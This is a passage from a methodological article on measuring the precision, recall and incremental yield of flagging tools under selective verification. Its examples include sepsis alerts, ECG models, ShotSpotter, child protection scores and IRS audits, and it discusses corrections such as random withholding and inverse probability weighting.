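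De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the data so that every dismissed report was harmless. Their results therefore show that the method works when call workers are right. If call workers tend to miss the same kinds of harmful cases, the method adds those errors to the training data, a risk they left for later research. Assuming that the 94,500 unchecked cases in the running example are sound would be much bolder than trusting the call workers, who at least consider each report before dismissing it, because nobody has looked at those cases.

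A later paper on the same hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated the effect of hiding the outcomes of dismissed reports during training. The model that only predicted call workers' decisions was unaffected, since those decisions remained visible. All the other methods became less accurate.

### Why heart models ranked untested patients backwards

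Selective checks can make a tool look better than it is, and they can also train a model to rank cases in the wrong order. Schubert and colleagues found this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), using records from a hospital emergency department. Patients had cardiac catheterisation within ten days of 2,437 visits, and after another 65,854 visits they had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

The researchers trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for serious cardiac events were 0.38 to 0.48, so a patient who later had such an event was more likely than not to have a lower score than one who didn't.

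Schubert and colleagues explain that some heart disease does not show up on an ECG. Doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result, so the patients they do test are often ill. The following invented numbers show the effect for 1,000 patients with a normal ECG and 1,000 with an abnormal one.

| ECG | Tested | Ill among tested | Untested | Ill among untested |
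|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 90 (90%) | 900 | 10 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients predicts a 90% risk for patients with a normal ECG and a 30% risk for those with an abnormal one. These predictions are correct for tested patients, but among untested patients, an abnormal ECG carries about 27 times the risk of a normal one, so the model ranks untested patients in the wrong order.

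Schubert and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a simulation, in which the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.38. They tried to correct it by giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested ones. This made no difference, because the ECGs did not record the symptoms that had led to the test. The Begg-Greenes correction fails for the same reason when nobody records the complaints. When Schubert and colleagues included the symptoms in the weights as well, the AUROC rose to 0.64.

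In a second experiment, the researchers trained separate models for different kinds of heart disease on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had an invasive examination of their arteries. They then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. The AUROC was 0.71 for the model of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, and 0.31 for the model of unstable angina, which may not. Serious cardiac events were six times as common in the tenth of patients the angina model scored lowest as in the tenth it scored highest.

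Selective testing may not fully explain the angina model's failure. In the Chongqing data, patients with a heart attack counted as not having unstable angina. The model could have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack, which would reverse its ranking even if doctors tested everyone. Among catheterised emergency patients, the model also tended to score those with serious events lower than those without (AUROC 0.40). The three models in the first experiment are better evidence for the effect of selective testing, because they were not trained to distinguish one kind of heart disease from another.

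### Retraining on null results and unchecked cases

Organisations often use the outcomes of checks to train the next version of a tool. The fraud detection system described earlier records a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it. Suppose the organisation in the example labels its 560 confirmed results "problem" and everything else "no problem". The "no problem" label is wrong for 440 cases. The verifier missed 140 of these problems (120 flagged cases and 20 complaint cases), and nobody looked for the other 300.

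Fewer than 0.5% of the 99,440 "no problem" labels are wrong, but these account for 44% of all the real problems. If the errors were spread evenly, a new model trained on these labels would underestimate every risk by the same proportion and still rank the cases correctly. Errors concentrated in certain kinds of case are more harmful.

Suppose two kinds of case both have a problem 12% of the time. Staff check all cases of the first kind but only half of the second, and the verifier finds 80% of the problems in the cases checked. A model trained on labels that count unchecked cases as having no problem estimates a risk of 9.6% for the first kind and 4.8% for the second. If the organisation flags cases with an estimated risk above 5%, it stops flagging the second kind, and staff check those cases only after a complaint. If complaints lead staff to check one in twenty of the cases with problems,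 the next version of the model estimates a risk of about 0.5%. The true risk is still 12%, but the lack of confirmed problems makes the decision not to flag these cases appear correct.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied this feedback loop in medicine, where researchers often label untested patients as healthy. They simulated a higher-risk and a lower-risk group of patients, then trained models on data in which every untested patient was labeled healthy. When doctors tested too few higher-risk patients, the model's accuracy differed between the groups, and the gap grew as testing fell. When doctors tested too few lower-risk patients, the difference in AUROC was at most 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss.

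Unequal testing doesn't always produce such a gap. Chang and colleagues show that it has no effect if the two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks. Unequal testing can also leave the ranking within each group intact if the patients at highest risk are the most likely to be tested. Their analysis assumes that the model is given all the information that directly determines who is ill, which hospital records rarely contain.

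The researchers compared 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients at one US medical centre to see whether testing rates differed. Black patients were less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and blood cultures. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it doesn't prove that doctors tested too few Black patients. But the difference in testing could affect sepsis models in particular, because the sepsis criteria described earlier require a culture. Fewer cultures would mean fewer recorded cases among Black patients even if sepsis were equally common in both groups.

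Leaving unchecked cases out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the model then learns only from cases that someone chose to check, as the ECG models did. Null results are more useful. In the example, 97% of the flagged cases with a null result are sound, and a model can learn from them which kinds of flag tend to be false. They do harm mainly when the verifier keeps missing the same kind of problem, because the new model then learns to miss it too. If the organisation stores null results and unchecked cases under separate codes, it can at least decide how much to trust each.

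In computer security, if analysts keep dismissing a kind of activity as harmless and the system is retrained to stop flagging it, an attacker can hide by imitating that activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, warns of such blind spots and of filters that gradually suppress too much. It found no established, auditable method of using analysts' verdicts to adjust a detector without these risks.

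## Establishing what triggered a verification

Customers complain about both flagged and unflagged cases. A complaint about a flagged case gives staff a second reason to check it, so confirming a problem no longer shows that the flag was useful. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 flagged cases in the example also drew a complaint, and these 500 contain 200 of the 600 real problems. The verifier still finds 80% of the problems.

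| Flagged cases | Checks | Real problems | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a complaint | 500 | 200 | 160 | 32% |
| Without a complaint | 4,500 | 400 | 320 | 7.1% |
| All | 5,000 | 600 | 480 | 9.6% |

Staff check every complaint, so they would have found the 160 problems in the first row without the tool. Only 320 of the 480 confirmed results depend on the flag.

### Precision, yield and incremental yield

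The tool's precision is still 12%, because a flagged case with a real problem counts as a correct flag even if a customer also noticed the problem. An analyst can estimate precision without knowing why staff checked each case, as long as staff checked every flagged case equally well.

The yield of flag-triggered checks, meaning the share that confirm a problem, depends on which signal reached staff first. Suppose the flag came before the complaint in half of the 500 overlapping cases, and that half contains half of the problems found in the overlap. Flags then triggered 4,750 checks, which confirmed 400 problems, a yield of 8.4%. If the complaints department worked faster and complaints always reached staff first, the yield would fall to 7.1%, even though the tool would be as good as before.

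Incremental yield is the number of confirmed results that the organisation would not have obtained without the flag. Without the tool, staff would check 1,000 complaints, half of them about cases that the tool doesn't flag, and would confirm 240 problems. With the tool, they make 5,500 checks and confirm 560. The tool therefore adds 4,500 checks and 320 confirmed results.

This changes the earlier cost calculation, in which a check cost 200 and a find was worth 5,000. The 4,500 additional checks cost 900,000 and produce finds worth 1,600,000, so they gain the organisation 700,000. That is half of the 1,400,000 calculated earlier for checking all 5,000 flags. The other half would have come from the complaints anyway.

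With more overlap, the tool could lose money at the same precision. If 1,000 of the flagged cases drew complaints and contained 450 of the 600 problems, the other 4,000 checks would cost 800,000 and produce 120 finds worth 600,000.

Incremental yield is only a count, so it leaves out the value of speed. When the flag comes first, staff may stop a stolen card several days before the cardholder notices. The cardholder's complaint would have led to the same confirmed result, but after more fraudulent payments. An organisation that cares about speed should also record how much earlier the flag arrived and what the delay would have cost.

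### How the trigger changes the check

A verifier often learns from a complaint what to look for. An investigator's job is much easier when a cardholder names the payment she doesn't recognise than when a screening tool gives a high score. Checks with a complaint may therefore confirm more problems partly because they are better checks.

The totals alone don't show which explanation is correct. The 160 confirmed results could come from 200 real problems and a verifier who finds 80% of them, or from 170 real problems and a verifier who finds 94%. An analyst who assumed a sensitivity of 80% for every check would overestimate precision in the second case.

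The flag may also improve a check that would have happened anyway. Suppose a verifier finds 70% of the problems with the complaint alone and 80% with both the complaint and the flag. Of the 200 problems in the overlapping cases, staff confirmed 160 with the flag and would have confirmed 140 without it. The 20 additional confirmations raise the incremental yield from 320 to 340.

In some US tax audits, the IRS selects an individual return with its older scoring formula, then sends the examiner the three issues that its newer line-by-line model ranks highest. According to TIGTA, examiners and their managers can drop any of these issues or add their own. An audit that ends in a change might therefore have found the error on a line that the model had not flagged.

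TIGTA suggests comparing the results of issues the model flags with those of issues examiners add. Suppose the model flags 300 issues across 100 audits. Examiners drop 100 of these issues, examine the other 200 and find errors in 40, a rate of 20%. They also add 50 issues and find errors in 25, a rate of 50%. Examiners could look at the whole return before adding an issue and may already have seen something wrong, so their higher rate may not mean that they have better judgement than the model.

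Nobody knows how many of the 100 dropped issues contained errors, so the 20% is not the model's precision either. If examiners are good at recognising unpromising issues, the model's precision is below 20%. The IRS could find out by asking examiners to examine a random sample of the issues they want to drop.

### One reason code for two causes

Many databases have a single field for the reason for a check. When a case has both a flag and a complaint, staff have to choose one, and their choice changes the apparent performance of both.

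| Code used for cases with both | Confirmed, as share of "flag" checks | Confirmed, as share of "complaint" checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 480 of 5,000 (9.6%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| Complaint | 320 of 4,500 (7.1%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

If a manager changed the coding rule in July, the tool would appear to lose a quarter of its yield that month and the complaints to become much more reliable. The organisation can avoid this by recording each trigger in its own field, with its arrival time. It should also record when someone saw the flag and when someone decided to check, since a flag that nobody had opened can't have caused the decision.

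Sometimes a later entry replaces the original trigger. The Chicago emergency dispatch system records an initial and a final type for each event. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found 171 events that began as ShotSpotter gunshot alerts but ended as another type, either because an officer changed the type to fit the situation or because the operator received more details. The office excluded these events from its analysis and kept 50,176 alerts. The excluded events are few by comparison, but they may include some of the alerts where police found a serious crime.

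Other organisations do not record the trigger in a usable form. According to TIGTA, the IRS division for large businesses has no audit results specific to the model it uses to select corporate returns. The division can calculate a no-change rate for large corporations, but not for those the model selected. The IRS also rejected a GAO recommendation to create codes that would track the costs and results of large partnership audits.

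Even a list of selected cases can mix triggers. TIGTA notes that three of the 82 partnership returns the IRS selected with its machine-learning model were not among the 150 it had sent to human reviewers. Those three must have been selected another way, so counting all 82 as the result of the model and its reviewers would give them undue credit or blame.

### Stops that cite no particular alert

Chicago police rules require officers to put an event number on every report of an investigatory stop, in which they briefly detain someone they suspect of a crime. In principle, this number links the stop to the alert that caused it. The Inspector General found such a link for 1,056 alerts, or 2.1% of the total. In about 80% of these matches, the officer had recorded only the last five of the ten digits, so the analysts had to reconstruct the rest.

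A search for mentions of ShotSpotter found another 1,366 stop reports without a matching number. The Inspector General read a sample of 72. In 13 of them, the officer identified a specific alert by its correct number in the text but had filed the stop under a different number. If the sample was typical, number-matching missed a link to an alert in about 250 of the 1,366 reports.

In another ten reports, officers referred to the general frequency of alerts in the area. Some gave it as part of their reason for stopping someone, and others as a reason to pat the person down for weapons. In one case, officers who mentioned alerts and gang conflicts chased a man who ran from them, and recovered a gun he had thrown onto a roof. That stop was the only one of the ten that the Inspector General could link to an arrest.

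No single alert caused these ten stops, so they don't appear in any count of what happened after an alert. But the system may still have contributed to them. Even an alert for which police found no evidence can add to an area's reputation for gunfire, and so help to cause a stop weeks later. If the alerts in an area are mostly false, officers may stop people there because of a pattern of gunfire that does not exist.

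A check can also find a different problem from the one that prompted it. In another Chicago case, officers responding to an alert of one gunshot saw a man walk out from the side of a building. They stopped him because of the alert, found what they suspected was crack cocaine and arrested him for drug possession. The arrest belongs in a count of what the system led to, but it should not raise the system's precision because it isn't evidence that anyone had fired a gun.

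An organisation can handle such cases by recording the suspected problem and the confirmed problem separately. Suppose 60 of the 480 confirmed results in the example were problems the tool was not designed to find. Apparent precision for the intended problem would be 420 ÷ 5,000, or 8.4%. The other 60 would still count towards incremental yield if staff found them only because of the flag. They are weak evidence of the tool's accuracy, since staff might have found just as many by checking 5,000 cases at random.

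### Matching flags and checks by time

If nobody recorded what triggered a check, analysts often match a flag to any check that soon follows it. This can credit the flag with checks that would have happened anyway. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* shows how many such matches can arise by coincidence. The study applied a sepsis model to the past records of 17,441 hospital stays, so no doctor could have acted on the alerts. The model would have raised an alert in 3,532 stays, and the study counted how many of these patients had a culture test relevant to sepsis in the following days.

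| Time after the first alert | Patients with a culture test | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 600 | 17.0% |
| 48 hours | 843 | 23.9% |
| 72 hours | 1,018 | 28.8% |

If the alerts had been live, an analyst using a 72-hour window could have credited them with more than a thousand tests that doctors ordered for other reasons. A shorter window reduces these coincidences but may miss checks that an alert did cause, especially if staff are slow to respond, so no window length solves both problems.

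The time window in which a case counts also affects estimates of precision. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version of Epic's model in two Houston emergency departments, where the alert appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. Of the patients with an alert, 31.4% had sepsis at some point during the hospital stay, but only 7.6% developed it within six hours after the alert. The lower figure is the better guide for a doctor who wants warning of imminent sepsis, while the higher one includes patients who already had sepsis when the alert appeared.

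### Sepsis alerts that arrive too late

Of the 2,253 patients in Houston with both an alert and sepsis, half had developed sepsis before the alert. The median lead time was zero. Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the alert helped little, because clinicians were treating half the cases without it.

The timing data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers dated sepsis from a rise in a score of organ failure, not from when a doctor suspected it or began treatment. An alert that comes after the rise could still reach a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis. The paper also gives two counts of alerts in the six hours before onset, 1,126 and 550, which are hard to reconcile.

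The check may even cause the flag. Ostermayer and colleagues note that orders for antibiotics and cultures may influence the model's score. A doctor who suspects sepsis could order a culture, raising the score and setting off the alert. If the culture confirms an infection, a database that records only the alert and the result will show a correct flag, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. The alert may also have prompted some of the orders, since it was live throughout the study.

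Researchers can test for this by giving the tool only the information available before anyone suspected a problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports such a test of Epic's model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it had all the data, 63% when it had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it had only data from before a blood culture. The article concludes that the model had learned to recognise doctors' suspicion instead of the illness.

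Some of that drop would probably occur with any tool. Patients are usually less ill before a doctor suspects sepsis, and their records contain fewer measurements, so the earlier prediction is harder. A fair comparison would measure how well doctors could identify the same patients at the same moment.

Other results are more favourable. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the AUROC fell only slightly or not at all when researchers used only predictions made before the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. Under one definition of sepsis, however, it fell to 0.75 when they used only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test used to assess the severity of sepsis. The measured performance therefore depends on which event researchers treat as the start of suspicion.

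The second version of Epic's model also seems to give more warning than the first. Wong and colleagues found that its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before signs that clinicians had recognized the condition, depending on the health system. At Oregon Health & Science University, though, the lower quartile of this lead time was zero, so about a quarter of the correct alerts there gave no useful warning.

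Lead time limits how many treatments a flag could have brought forward. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* uses timestamps to count the sepsis patients for whom the model would have raised a flag before a doctor ordered antibiotics, or for whom no doctor ordered them within 12 hours. It looks separately at patients for whom staff had ordered neither a sepsis screening nor a blood culture within half an hour of triage, because a flag could matter most for them. But the count doesn't show how many of the patients a doctor was about to treat anyway.

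### Emergency calls and gunshot alerts in Fayetteville

Fayetteville, North Carolina, keeps better records of its gunshot alerts than of its 911 calls about gunfire, which makes it hard to tell what the alerts add. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) examined the system's first 18 months in three zones of about one square mile each. Police procedures require officers to log the result of every alert in detail, but there is no such procedure for the calls, and the data had no comparable outcomes for incidents that police knew about only from a call.

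By the evaluators' measure, police confirmed 137 of the 204 alerts that came with a 911 call (67%) and 183 of the 771 that didn't (24%). The gap resembles the one between 32% and 7.1% in the example. The measure may explain part of it, since locating a witness was enough for confirmation and a caller may be a witness. It can't explain all of it, because officers also found shell casings after 52.5% of the alerts with a call and only 16.5% of those without.

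Officers spent about 19 minutes at the scene when there was both an alert and a call, compared with 10 or 11 minutes when there was only one. The times alone do not show whether officers searched more thoroughly because two signals made a shooting seem more likely, or stayed longer because they had found evidence to collect.

If every 911 call would have led to the same discovery without the alert, 183 of the 320 confirmations depended on the system. The true number could be higher, because the alert gave officers a precise location and they arrived about seven minutes after it, compared with nine minutes after a call alone. They may therefore have found evidence they would have missed with only a caller's description.

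It could also be lower, because residents may stop calling when they expect the sensors to report gunfire. After the system began, calls about gunfire fell 37% in the three zones, from 307 to 194, and 20% elsewhere, from 3,581 to 2,858. If calls in the zones had fallen by the same percentage as elsewhere, there would have been about 50 more. Gettleman and Kendall caution that the difference may have another cause, such as a larger decline in shootings in the zones. But the Chicago Inspector General cites a study from St. Louis that found such calls fell by about 30% after the city installed sensors.

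This kind of substitution is a problem for any calculation based on overlapping triggers. In the example, we assumed that customers would complain about the same 500 flagged cases with or without the tool. If some customers stop complaining because they trust the organisation to notice problems, the tool gets credit for finds that complaints would once have produced.

Fayetteville's records are also inconsistent about the triggers. The log of alerts links 204 of 975 entries to a 911 call, while the dispatch data for the zones link 106 of 791 alerts to one. Some of the difference may arise because the log can contain several entries for one incident. In 19 entries, two columns of the log contradict each other about whether there was a call. For 51 alerts, the dispatch system is recorded as receiving the alert before the sensors detected the sound, so at least one of the clocks or entries was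 wrong. An analyst who used these times to decide which signal came first would sometimes get the order wrong.

### Running the tool in silence

An organisation can avoid many of these difficulties by running the tool for a while without showing its flags to anyone. The software records each flag and when it was raised, and staff check cases for the usual reasons. Afterwards, an analyst can see which flagged cases staff found on their own and how long it took them.

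In the example, a silent run would produce 5,000 hidden flags. Staff would check the 500 with complaints and confirm 160 problems. Those 160 are 3.2% of the flags and 32% of the checks, but neither figure is the tool's precision, because nobody has checked the other 4,500 cases. The silent run shows what the organisation finds without the flags. If the organisation then switches the flags on and confirms 480 problems among the next 5,000 flagged cases, the difference of 320 is an estimate of the incremental yield.

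The estimate assumes that nothing else changed between the two periods. If fraud became more common or the organisation hired better investigators, the estimate would include the effects of those changes as well as the tool's. Staff who know that the tool is coming may also start looking for the kinds of case it will flag during the silent period, which would make the comparison unfair.

Replaying the tool on old records gives similar information to a live silent run and takes fewer resources. In *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, 11% of the patients with an alert met the criteria for sepsis. But a replay can overstate the tool's performance if the old records contain entries that staff added or corrected later, which a live tool wouldn't have had. A replay also doesn't show how doctors would respond to the alerts.

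### Withholding flags at random

Random withholding compares shown and hidden flags in the same period. Each time the tool raises a flag, the software randomly shows or hides it. Suppose it hides one flag in ten, or 500 of the 5,000. On average, 50 of the hidden cases draw a complaint, and these contain 20 real problems. Staff check the 50 cases and confirm 16 problems.

Staff check all 4,500 cases whose flags they can see and confirm 432 problems, or 48 per 500. The difference between 48 and 16 is 32 per 500 flags, or 320 for all 5,000. This matches the incremental yield in the example, and the analyst got it without reason codes or time windows.

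The analysis has to count every confirmed result in both groups, whatever triggered the check. An analyst who left out the complaint cases because "the flag didn't cause them" would compare 32 confirmed results per 500 shown flags without a complaint to zero among hidden flags without one. That gives the right answer here only because complaints led to equally good checks in both groups. If flags also improved the checks of complaint cases, leaving those cases out would miss the improvement.

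With 500 hidden flags, the estimate is fairly rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 230 to 410 additional finds, and with only 100 hidden flags it would run from about 140 to 500. The analyst should also follow both groups for the same length of time, since complaints about the hidden cases may arrive months later.

The comparison will make flags look less useful than they are if staff can see hidden flags by another route, such as a score that still appears in the case-management tool. Random withholding also can't detect effects on people who don't know which flags are hidden. If Fayetteville's residents call 911 less often because the city has sensors, they will also call less often when an alert is hidden. A trial there would then measure what showing an alert adds, but overestimate what installing the system adds. To measure the effect of installing it, the city would have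 to compare areas with and without sensors.

### Withheld alerts as a measure of accuracy

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) proposed random withholding for a different purpose. It concerns tools that predict whether a blood test will give an abnormal result. When a doctor orders a test whose result the tool can predict with confidence, an alert suggests not doing it. The alert prevents a check instead of triggering one, because a doctor who agrees skips the test that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

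The better such a tool works, the lower its measured accuracy can be, because the remaining results come mostly from tests where its confidence was low. A hospital that monitors only those results might switch off a good tool.

The solution is to hide some alerts with a known probability, so that the doctor goes ahead with the test, and then weight each of those results by 1 divided by the probability of hiding an alert. Suppose the tool is confident about 1,000 tests and unsure about another 1,000. It predicts 96% of the first group correctly and 65% of the second, for an overall accuracy of 80.5%. If doctors follow every alert and the software hides 5% of them, the hospital gets results for 50 of the confident predictions, of which 48 are right.

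Without weights, the hospital would count 48 + 650 correct predictions out of 1,050, an accuracy of 66%. With weights, each of the 50 results counts 20 times, so the hospital counts 960 + 650 out of 2,000 and gets the correct 80.5%.

Corbin and colleagues first tested the weights on sets of 10,000 artificial cases, for a tool with a true AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC appeared to be 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have a known outcome, and 0.91 when easy cases were. When the outcome itself affected which results were known, the AUROC and recall stayed correct, but precision did not. The true precision was 75%, but it appeared to be 61% when negative results were more likely to be known and 86% when positive ones were. Weighting corrected all these errors, but only because the researchers knew the probability of seeing each result.

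They then trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three tests: haematocrit, troponin I and sodium. They trained each model on 40,000 tests and evaluated it on 10,000 tests from 2020. They simulated the alerts by deleting the results of tests that an alert would have prevented. The unweighted AUROC was up to 20% too low, depending on the alert threshold. The weighted estimate agreed with the true value on average at every setting.

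Hiding fewer alerts makes the weighted estimate less stable. If the software hides only 1% of them, each hidden alert stands for 100 cases, and a few unusual results can change the estimate a lot. The researchers varied the probability of hiding an alert from 1% to 99%, and the spread of the estimates grew as that probability approached zero.

Corbin and colleagues advise against using the results of tests that doctors ordered despite an alert, because doctors probably override alerts for reasons that the records don't contain, such as how ill a patient looks. They treat those results as missing and rely instead on the random draw, whose probability they know exactly.

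The study doesn't show how the method would work in a real hospital, since nobody saw an alert. It also doesn't carry over directly to tools whose flags trigger checks. Hiding one of Corbin and colleagues' alerts produces a result that the hospital would otherwise lack, but hiding a fraud flag usually prevents the check that would have produced a result. Hiding fraud flags still measures incremental yield, but it leaves most of the hidden cases without a verdict.

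### Random access to a child protection tool

A tool may help people decide what to check without itself triggering any checks. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such a tool at a US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care within two years, while for the others they had only their usual information.

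Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. With the score, the teams investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Access did not change the overall share of reports they investigated or lead to more investigations of children with high scores.

An analyst who counted the investigations that followed high scores would have seen no increase and might have concluded that the tool had no effect. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left workers more time to consider the new allegation and whether the family's situation had changed. The notes that teams wrote during their discussions support this explanation but don't prove it.

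The trial also avoided the problem of missing outcomes. Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what investigators found. But injuries are an indirect measure, since they include ordinary accidents and exclude much neglect and abuse that never leads to a hospital visit.

The 21% is the effect of having access to the tool, not of reading its score. Teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they could, so in some of those decisions nobody may have looked at the score. The same pool of about 170 workers handled families in both groups. If they applied what they learned from the tool to families in the group without access, the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

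Randomizing access to the tool measures a broader effect than random withholding does, because it covers everything that changes when people have the tool, including how they treat low scores. However, it can't show which individual flags had an effect.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

An organisation that can't randomise may be able to estimate the flag's effect by comparing cases just above and just below the tool's threshold. These cases have almost the same score, so they should have a similar risk, but only those above the threshold are flagged. Suppose the 500 flagged cases with the lowest scores contain 20 real problems, and staff confirm 16. The 500 unflagged cases with the highest scores contain nearly as many, but staff check only those with a complaint and confirm four. The flag adds 12 confirmed problems per 500 cases at the threshold, compared with 32 per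 500 across all flags.

The lower figure is the useful one for deciding where to set the threshold. If staff make 480 additional checks to get the 12 finds, they spend 96,000 on finds worth 60,000, and the organisation should probably flag fewer cases. But the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 21 additional finds includes the break-even point of just over 19.

Sometimes crossing the threshold only makes a check more likely. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where guidelines strongly encourage call workers to investigate the highest-scoring reports but leave the decision to them. Suppose that workers at such a hotline investigated 80 of every 100 reports just above the threshold and confirmed harm in 8, and investigated 50 of every 100 just below it and confirmed harm in 5. The 30 extra investigations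 would have produced 3 extra confirmed results, a yield of 10%.

The comparison fails if anything else changes at the threshold. A second rule might send the same cases to more experienced staff, or someone might adjust a score to push a case over the threshold. The comparison also shows nothing about cases far from the threshold. Grimon and Mills note that earlier threshold studies could measure effects only at the threshold, while their trial covered children at all levels of risk.

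A threshold that depends on capacity, like the one in the fraud system described earlier, allows comparisons across a wider range of scores. An analyst can compare payments that raise a flag on quiet days with payments that have the same scores but don't raise one on busy days. The comparison is fair only if the kind of fraud is the same on quiet and busy days, which is doubtful around holidays.

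### When it is acceptable to withhold a flag

Withholding a flag can let a real problem continue. In the example, the 500 hidden flags include 40 real problems without a complaint, and the verifier would have found 32 of them. Hiding the flags also avoids checks on 410 sound cases. At the earlier prices, the organisation loses 160,000 from the missed finds and saves 90,000 on checks, so the trial costs it 70,000. That may be worth paying to learn whether to keep spending 900,000 on additional checks.

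Money is a poor measure when the missed problem is a child's injury or a death from sepsis. Trials in medicine are usually justified because nobody yet knows whether the treatment helps, and this is often true of screening tools. Ostermayer and colleagues argue that proving a model's value requires a comparison with clinicians who don't have it. If an alert has a median lead time of zero, hiding it may do patients little harm, and showing it may harm them if it makes staff less attentive to other alerts.

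The argument for withholding a tool from some families becomes weaker as evidence accumulates. Before the child protection trial, nobody knew whether the score would help, and some states had held back from such tools over concerns about bias. After a 21% reduction in injuries in the trial, withholding the same tool from families in the same county would be much harder to justify. A trial should therefore have a rule for stopping early, and someone other than the tool's developer should apply it.

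The consequences of hiding a flag also depend on what happens next. A doctor who doesn't see one of Corbin and colleagues' alerts goes ahead with a test she had already decided to order. The patient may have an unnecessary blood test but loses no care. A hidden fraud flag leaves the cardholder worse off unless someone else notices the theft. A bank can refund the stolen money, but the harm from a missed case of sepsis can't be reversed that way.

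Organisations can reduce the harm by hiding only low-scoring flags, but then they learn nothing about the high-scoring ones. They can also delay flags instead of suppressing them. If the software shows them after two days, the analyst can count how many problems other triggers revealed in the meantime, and staff can still act on the rest. A two-day delay works for tax returns, which change little in that time, but is far too long for sepsis.

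When staff cannot check every flag, a lottery need not reduce the number of checks. If there is time for 2,000 of the 5,000 flags, the organisation could check the 1,500 with the highest scores and draw the other 500 at random from the remaining 3,500. It would lose some finds if the scores in that group were informative, but the trial would not leave anyone unchecked while an investigator was free to help.

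## Sampling and correction methods

A lottery for scarce checks also helps with measurement because it gives every flag a known chance of selection. Suppose the 1,500 highest-scoring flags in the example contain 425 real problems and the other 3,500 contain 175. Staff check the whole first group and confirm 340 problems, then check 500 flags drawn at random from the second group and confirm 20. They have confirmed problems in 18% of their 2,000 checks. But each flag in the second group had a one-in-seven chance of being drawn, so each one checked represents seven flags, and the 20 confirmed problems count as 140. The weighted total is 480 problems among 5,000 flags, or 9.6%, the same rate staff would have found by checking every flag.

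### Weighting each check by its chance of selection

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and Corbin and colleagues used it with their hidden alerts. To measure recall as well as precision, staff also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose they check all 5,000 flags and 2,375 of the 95,000 unflagged cases, or one in 40. The sample contains ten real problems on average, and the verifier confirms eight.

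| Group | Cases | Checked | Confirmed | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 2,375 | 8 | 40 | 320 |

Estimated recall is 480 ÷ (480 + 320), or 60%, which is correct. The arithmetic is the same as in the Begg-Greenes correction, but a random draw satisfies the correction's assumption, which complaints violated.

The verifier's misses again cancel out because they are equally common in flagged and unflagged cases. They don't cancel out if the verifier does worse on unflagged cases, perhaps because staff don't know where to look. If staff found only half of the problems in the sample, they would confirm five, and recall would appear to be 71%. Staff can reduce this risk by mixing the sampled cases with flagged ones and checking both without seeing the flags, although they may then miss some problems that the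 flags would have helped them find.

Wrong confirmations are a bigger danger, because nearly all the sampled cases are sound. If the verifier wrongly confirmed a problem in one of every 200 sound cases, the sample would produce about 12 false confirmations and eight correct ones. Each would count 40 times, and estimated recall would fall to 39%. A second, more thorough check of those 20 cases would remove most of the error with little extra work.

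Checks that staff make for other reasons can still be used in the estimate if they are weighted correctly. Staff already check all 500 unflagged cases with a complaint, so the 80 problems they confirm there each have a weight of 1. If they also check one in 60 of the remaining 94,500 cases and confirm four problems in those 1,575 checks, each has a weight of 60, and together they count as 240. The total for unflagged cases is again 320. The uncertainty is about the same as with 2,375 random checks, because staff have already found a quarter of the problems by checking the cases with complaints.

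An organisation that did not set each case's chance of being checked can try to estimate it from its records. Arifin and Yusof describe a method that predicts this chance from the flag and other recorded information, then weights each checked case by the inverse of its predicted chance. Another method adds a second model, which predicts who has the problem, and gives the right answer if either model is correct. Neither method can correct for unrecorded reasons why some cases were checked and others were not.

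### How many unflagged cases to check

The sample produced only eight confirmed results, and could easily have produced four or twelve by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the number of confirmable problems among the unflagged cases is about 140 to 630, so the interval for recall is about 43% to 78%. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more checks, at the earlier price of 200 each.

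| Unflagged cases checked | Expected confirmed | 95% interval for recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 594 | 2 | 29% to 93% | 118,800 |
| 2,375 | 8 | 43% to 78% | 475,000 |
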